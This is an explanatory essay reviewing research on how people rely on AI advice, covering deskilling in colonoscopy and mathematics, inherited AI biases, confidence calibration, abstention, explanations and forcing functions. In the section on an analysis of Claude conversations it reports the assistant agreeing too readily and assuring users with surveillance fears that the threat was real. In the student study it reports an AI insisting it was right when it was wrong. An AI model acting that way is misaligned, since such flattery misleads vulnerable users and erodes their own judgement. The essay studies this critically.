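| Change | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | A sailor forgets how to navigate by the stars | People do worse alone after using the tool, while similar people who never used it don't |
| Skill never learned | A pupil copies answers and can't solve equations | Learners who get the tool at random later do worse alone than learners who don't |
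| Borrowed bias | A clerk goes on making a program's mistakes after the office drops it | People repeat the tool's particular mistakes without it, and people who never used it don't |
| Misplaced confidence | A student feels as sure alone as she did with a chatbot | People's confidence in their unaided answers matches their accuracy less well than before |

One of these changes can happen without the others. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths can ask a colleague for help if she knows she has, but she probably won't if she feels as sure as ever.

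### Doctors who found fewer growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced a program to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the program came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the introduction with those from the three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when the doctors were still getting used to the program.

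Doctors working alone found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the program was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods. These are more likely to become cancer, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare in the study to be sure.

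The main weakness is the lack of comparison clinics that carried on without the program. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The doctors may have been more rushed or tired. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

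Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear around a growth may move her eyes less when she works without the tool. She would still miss growths, but could probably recover by searching as she used to, whereas a doctor who had lost the skill would need to practise it again.

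### Doctors after the program had gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of a detection program. Over 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

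| Doctors | Before | With the program | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse alone after using the program than before. But the results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall to about 23 per cent, a rise to about 31 per cent, or anything in between, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss.

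Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using a program on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline in Poland may therefore be temporary and fade once the program has gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on their program, since it made no measurable difference to them even while it was on.

The less experienced doctors are harder to judge because they were still learning, and ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill over the average of about 17 months between the first phase and the last. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the loss and that there is no established way to prevent it.

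### Mathematics that students don't learn

Unlike experienced doctors, students who relied on a tool from the start have no old habits to go back to. Randomized trials give the best evidence here because they can show what similar students would have learned without the tool.

Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues ran such a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, some of whom used GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Koch (2026) reports in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints but not the answer did 127 per cent better in practice, and the harm in the exam was much smaller. So the harm seems to depend on what work the tool leaves for the student to do.

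In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but when they later worked alone, they did worse and gave up sooner. Some of the decline may therefore come from less effort rather than missing knowledge.

These trials were short, and small compared with the number of students who now use chatbots. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and adjust a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time spent learning word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9 per cent in college, 31.3 per cent in high school and 9.0 per cent in middle school, with no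 clear change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

On a separate college placement test, students also began to answer word problems faster, but only when unsupervised. This is good evidence that many students were using AI.

To find out whether students were learning less, the researchers examined 6,698 supervised answers to randomly assigned questions. The odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 60 per cent of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 53 per cent would do so after the fall. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

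Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains both changes. But the changes could have different causes. Students who use AI during an unsupervised test will get more word problems right whether or not they have learned less. Something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, could have made word problems harder for students under supervision. The records for these questions begin in mid-2020, so they don't include results from before the pandemic.

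The researchers also never observed anyone using AI, and they measured study time in a different group of students from the one that took the placement test. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. But the result agrees with the classroom trial, which doesn't have these weaknesses.

Learning with AI doesn't always leave people worse off. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with a detection program later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without one. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. But a program that marks a growth while the trainee is looking may work like an instructor, whereas a chatbot that supplies the whole solution leaves a student with little to practise.

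### Mistakes that outlast the tool

People can also learn something false from a tool. Glickman and Sharot found in experiments that people's own judgements of faces shifted towards a program's bias, but they didn't test whether the shift lasted after people stopped using the program.

Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants performed a simulated medical diagnosis task, some with help from a program that made systematic mistakes. When those participants later did the task alone, they made the same mistakes as the program.

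Lack of ability can't easily explain this. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later paper on the same problem, describes the task as having clear criteria and being one people could do well without help, and the program's mistakes as noticeable. Participants seem to have picked up a wrong rule for a task they could already do. The decline among the Polish doctors was different. They found fewer of the growths they were looking for, but no program had steered them towards a particular mistake.

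The same paper mentions a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. If those criteria were good, the clinicians had learned something useful, so a change in people's unaided judgement isn't always a decline. The experiments by Vicente and Matute also don't show how long hospital clinicians would keep making a mistake they had learned from an AI, since later test results could expose it.

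### Confidence that follows the machine's

In a randomized experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect persisted when the system was no longer involved, and for most people it made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Koch reports that telling people straight away whether they were right reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

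If Maya, the passport checker, worked with a program that reported very high confidence in almost everything, she could become surer of her own answers without getting better at comparing faces. She would then reject too many of Omar's corrections. A program that always reported low confidence could instead make her doubt answers she should keep.

People may also misjudge how well they do while they have the tool. Koch describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people solved logic problems with a language model. They scored about 3 points above the usual standard but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. This doesn't show that they would misjudge their unaided work, since they had the model's help throughout. But a student who takes the quality of her assisted work as a sign of her own ability could easily make that mistake.

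### Students who felt they knew less than the AI

Some people who rely on AI lose confidence in themselves instead. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who spent a semester building a web application in teams. The course encouraged them to use AI. Many didn't know the programming tools the project required, and they found the early deadlines tight.

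In surveys and group discussions, some students described relying on AI until they had a program they couldn't understand. When it broke, they had to ask the AI to fix it. One student who was stuck checked the answer by asking a different model, which gave similar answers. Another said they felt shame at having to rely on AI "rather than my own knowledge".

One student called AI an "intelligent gaslighter" because it insisted it was right when it wasn't. Another said the AI kept telling them that part of the program had to change. They disagreed and never made the change, but kept reconsidering because the AI seemed to know more. Cassee and colleagues accept that AI has no malicious intent, so the usual definition of gaslighting doesn't fully apply. The second student's doubt was also partly reasonable, since they admitted not fully understanding what the program needed.

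A student from another team said none of them felt they knew more than the AI, "so it was like, why would we not just trust it?" For a single decision, this reasoning is close to Maya's switching rule. But each decision they handed over left them with more code they didn't understand, which made them less able to judge the next one. Someone can therefore defer sensibly each time and still end up unable to tell when deferring is a mistake.

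Other students kept their own judgement. One who had already worked with the same tools reviewed all the AI's code and could fix its problems. Some who had relied heavily on the AI began doing more of the work themselves after the teachers eased the deadlines and taught a session on using AI.

These accounts show what self-doubt was like for some students, but not how common it was, which Cassee and colleagues deliberately didn't count. They also left out teams with serious personal conflicts. They had no comparison group and didn't test the students' skills, so we can't tell how much they would have learned without AI. Some students may not have noticed how much they relied on it. Students repeatedly denied letting AI decide how to structure their programs, but one then described asking it which files the program needed and what to put in them.

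In a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals, which Koch also describes, people who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported putting in more. The survey can't show which came first. People may think less because they trust AI, or they may use it mainly for work they don't want to think about.

### What records of conversations can show

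Researchers can study what people type instead of relying on their own accounts. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic and two are at the University of Toronto.

The researchers call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Since one conversation rarely shows whether this has happened, they mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. For example, they rated the potential to distort someone's view of reality as severe if the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information.

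About 1 conversation in 1,300 met that description. About 1 in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

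The AI most often distorted users' view of reality by agreeing too readily with what they already believed. Some users with elaborate fears of surveillance asked whether they were crazy, and the AI assured them that the threat was real. Most experiments on advice study what happens when a source contradicts someone, so they would miss this problem. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which suggests that people may not recognise the danger at the time.

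Some users deferred to the AI against their own judgement. They sent personal messages it had written for them, then came back to say the words weren't really theirs or that they should have followed their intuition. These figures leave out users who never came back to complain, so Sharma and colleagues think the rates of actual harm are probably higher.

The reported rate could also be too high. Anthropic's own models rated the conversations, and when problems are this rare, even a few false alarms would inflate the rate noticeably. If the models wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but that isn't a very demanding test on a four-level scale.

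Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its product looking safe. It provided the conversations and the models that rated them, and outsiders can't check the conversations because they are private. But the findings are unflattering, and they include signs that such conversations became more common during 2025, at least among those that users had sent feedback on.

The researchers saw single conversations and didn't follow the same people over time, which is the most serious limitation for judging long-term decline. A user who asks the AI what to say to her partner may be losing confidence in her own judgement, or she may always have taken such questions to a friend. To tell which, researchers would need to follow her for months and test how she decides without help.

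### When a lost skill is worth the price

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as harm. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where she wants to go, probably more reliably than before. She also no longer needs to practise, so she can spend that time on something else.

The colonoscopy figures show how such a trade could work. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain applied to the Polish clinics, and AI caused the fall in unaided detection, doctors would find adenomas in 36.5 per cent of examinations with the program and 22.4 per cent without it. If they had never used it, they would find them in 28.4 per cent. Patients would therefore be better off on average as long as the program was available for more than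 about 43 per cent of examinations.

But the gain may be much smaller in ordinary practice. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with the program than without it. If a tool doesn't improve results, there is no gain to make up for any loss of skill.

Even good average results can hide a serious risk if the tool fails. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that a cyber-attack could suddenly leave doctors without AI, and that they might then do worse than they did before they had it. A hospital can prepare by making sure, before any attack, that enough of its staff can still do the work unaided.

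Losing a skill is much more dangerous when people need that skill to check the tool. A driver who can't navigate by the stars can still see that a bridge is missing and ignore her GPS. But a doctor can notice a growth that the program missed only if she is good at finding growths herself, and a student who never learned to solve equations can't tell whether a chatbot has solved one correctly. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a program's mistakes therefore needs them to keep their ability to work without it.

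## What makes people follow good advice and reject bad advice

Hospitals want doctors to catch a program's mistakes and accept its corrections, but a measure that helps with one can hurt the other. Suppose that when a doctor and the program disagree, the program is right 70 per cent of the time and the doctor is right the rest of the time. If doctors switch to the program's answer in 80 per cent of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, they end up right in 62 per cent of them. If a stern warning cuts the switch rate to 50 per cent, doctors follow less bad advice but also less good advice, and they end up right in only 50 per cent of disagreements.

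The warning changed how often the doctors deferred to the AI, but they were no better at choosing when to defer. Their scores for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance added up to 1 both before and after the warning. An intervention that helps people tell good advice from bad should raise that total. But in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, features meant to improve reliance made it more appropriate in seven, made it less appropriate in five and had no explicit effect in six.

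### Answering before seeing the advice

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use advice better if they answer first. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. A face-recognition program was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs, though participants didn't know this figure. In the last of three experiments, 86 people judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the program's answer shown from the start. For another 40 pairs, they answered first and saw the program's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

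Participants kept their initial answer 84 per cent of the time when it was right and the program was wrong, and 41 per cent of the time when it was wrong and the program was right. Their two reliance scores, the rate of keeping right answers and the rate of switching away from wrong ones, add up to about 1.43, well above the 1 expected from random switching.

But that doesn't show that answering first caused them to choose well. The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report imply these rates of accuracy:

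| | First answers, before any advice | Advice shown at once | Advice shown after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Program wrong | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| All pairs | 88% | 92% | 93% |

The overall difference between the two ways of giving advice could easily be chance. But on the pairs that the program got wrong, people did significantly better when they saw its answer at once. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to participants who answered first and made the same mistake as the program, because they saw no advice and had no prompt to look again. Without those cases, people did better when they answered first. That comparison is unfair, though, because it keeps only the pairs that participants had already judged correctly. Each participant also saw only about three pairs that the program got wrong in each condition.

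Answering before seeing the advice can help people keep a correct perception. Someone who sees a program's answer of "match" beside two faces may look for similarities and overlook a difference in the ears. If she has already studied the faces and noticed that difference, she has a reason of her own to weigh against the program's answer.

Committing to a first answer can also entrench a mistake, because accepting a correction then means admitting the mistake. Participants who rightly switched to the program's answer were no more confident in their final answer than those who ended up wrong, while those who rightly rejected the program's answer were more confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with about 42 per cent lower odds of adopting an AI system's conflicting recommendation.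 Some of this resistance is sensible, since people following the switching rule should also keep the answers they are surest of. It becomes a problem when someone's confidence comes from having committed to an answer rather than from having seen the faces clearly.

Letting people decide when to see advice didn't solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could ask for the program's answer, and did so for about 27 per cent of pairs. They followed it more readily when they had asked for it. By not asking, they avoided some of the program's mistakes but missed some of its corrections, so their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw its answer.

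### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence score could help people decide which advice to follow, if the score is accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The system was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its average confidence differed between groups.

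| System's average confidence | Advice participants adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People who used the overconfident system followed more wrong advice, and those who used the underconfident system rejected more right advice. Only a little over a quarter of each group noticed that the system's confidence was wrong.

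In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated system now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident system followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their final results did not significantly improve. They had lost trust in the system's answers as well as its confidence percentages, although the answers were as accurate as before. Similarly, the warning given to doctors made them switch less often without helping them choose when to switch.

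With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a system's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to use an AI system's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right, and told them the result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident system, people's accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten, about the same as with a well-calibrated one. When the researchers reversed the confidence scores, so that high confidence meant the system was probably wrong, 44 per cent of people failed to learn the pattern.

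That task was easier than most real decisions. Someone who used the system's confidence perfectly would have been right 97 per cent of the time. Participants also had no useful judgement of their own, because the system was supposedly deciding which colour of dots was more numerous when the numbers were equal. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash has her own opinion to weigh and seldom gets prompt feedback on 50 pieces of the chatbot's advice.

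*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research from 2022 in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI model appeared more confident than it should have been. The exaggeration could partly make up for people giving advice too little weight, but it would hurt people who already defer too much. The 2025 paper tested another approach, adjusting accurate confidence scores for the way people tend to misread probabilities. This improved people's decisions, so even a well-calibrated score can mislead the person reading it.

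A language model's answer is harder to score because it may contain several claims, some more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or highlighting on the most uncertain words.

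None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and scores for each step also led people to check the internet less, which they may have done because they treated the scores as a substitute.

The scores weren't a good substitute. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with accurate scores, because they wanted to reflect current models, which are often overconfident when wrong. A model may also give a word a low probability only because several other words would do equally well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether accurate scores for each claim would help.

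How a model words its uncertainty may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

### Systems that sometimes stay silent

A system can also withhold its answer when it isn't sure enough, which researchers call *abstention*. How much this helps depends on how accurate the user is alone. Maya, the passport checker, did best by following one program's high-confidence answers and judging the other photographs herself, so she would lose nothing if the program gave no answer on its low-confidence photographs. A trainee who is right only 55 per cent of the time would do worse without those answers, because 65 per cent of them are correct. If he follows every answer the program gives, abstention lowers his overall accuracy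 from 80 to 75 per cent.

People may also react to an AI system's choice not to give advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. An AI system advised one group every time. The researchers told the other group that the system would advise only when its input was judged beneficial, and it gave them no advice on two of the decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often they changed their answer to match it.

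| Participants | System that always advised | System that was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 30 per cent in self-rated expertise | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The silences made people who considered themselves experts more willing to take later advice. Everyone else became slightly less willing, which could be chance, but the two groups clearly responded differently. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, and their actual accuracy made no detectable difference.

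Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people tire of repeatedly comparing their own view with a recommendation, and that they get a rest when the system occasionally gives no advice. Among self-rated experts whose first answers were poor, acceptance of advice fell from 57 to 41 per cent over the experiment when the system always gave advice, but rose from 61 to 67 per cent when it sometimes gave none. The silences therefore seem to have prevented a decline more than they created new trust.

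Self-rated experts with the sometimes silent system also reported less mental effort, averaging 2.1 out of 5 compared with 2.6. Tiredness may partly explain why acceptance rose, but in the researchers' own analysis, the difference in effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, and most of the increase remains unexplained. Participants also rated their effort after making all their decisions.

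The experiment can't show whether silence helps people reject bad advice, because the system never gave any. The researchers also made the system silent at random, so the advice it gave was no better than the advice they withheld. This design isolates people's reaction to silence, but it means accepting more advice could never do harm. With a less reliable system, the same change in self-rated experts might lead them to follow more of its mistakes.

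### Explanations and the cost of checking them

In experiments, explaining a system's answers has often failed to help people notice when its reasoning is wrong, although designers hoped it would. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that explanations can make people rely on a system more without improving how well the person and the system perform together. Koch describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

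An AI system's explanation can sound convincing without describing how the system reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes how plausible an explanation is to a reader from how faithful it is to what the model did. An unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence and hide the reason for a mistake. Even a faithful explanation helps only if the reader can judge its reasoning.

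To explain the mixed results, Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), their five studies, with 731 people in total, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, checking a route drawn through a maze is much quicker than solving the maze, because you only have to follow the line. Someone given a page of text about left and right turns instead may reasonably decide not to check the route.

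This suggests that explanations should point to something people can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. But people have to read the sources to catch mistakes with them. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, citations can also raise trust in answers they only weakly support.

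### Making people stop and think

Another way to keep people from accepting advice too quickly is to interrupt them. Doctors and pilots already use checklists and deliberate pauses to do this. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar interruptions for AI advice, which they called *cognitive forcing functions*. These include making people answer before they see the system's recommendation, or withholding information until they ask for it.

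In their experiment on nutrition choices, these methods reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Kokje and colleagues point out that the results combined several methods, so we can't tell how well each one worked. People also disliked being interrupted. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the methods which reduced over-reliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome, so people may well turn such features off if they can.

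Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In another study, people relied less on wrong answers when the system gave a partial solution than when it gave no explanation, and they relied on them even less when it showed the complete solution.

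A pause gives people time to check an answer but not the knowledge to find a mistake, so it probably helps most when they could have spotted the problem by looking. Payment and immediate feedback worked well for Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which most people can check with some effort. Neither would help much with a question about an unfamiliar disease that people had no way to look up.

### Learning how often you are right

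People who know how good a system is can still use it badly if they misjudge themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju studied 249 people and found that those who overestimated their ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Some participants also received a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. It helped people who had overrated themselves rely on the system more appropriately, but it may have made things worse for people who had underrated themselves.

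Shuai Ma and colleagues also tried to change people's confidence in themselves rather than their knowledge of the system. Koch reports that people with better-calibrated confidence used AI advice more rationally and got better results with it, as the switching rule predicts.

Someone can practise calibration by writing down how sure she is of each judgement and later comparing these estimates with how often she was right. If Maya is overconfident, she would learn from the record to accept more of Omar's corrections. But she also needs to know which of her answers are likely to be wrong. If she were right about 75 per cent of travellers and said "75 per cent" for every one, she would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell when to overrule him.

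Training has to tell people what to do differently, and even then it doesn't always work. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals learned about common thinking errors and how to avoid them. They then made fewer diagnostic mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. In another study, similar training did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Neither study tested how people use AI advice.

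The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. After a delay this year, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Nobody seems to have shown that awareness alone is enough to prevent the bias, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept chatbots' wrong answers even though the major platforms warn them to double-check.
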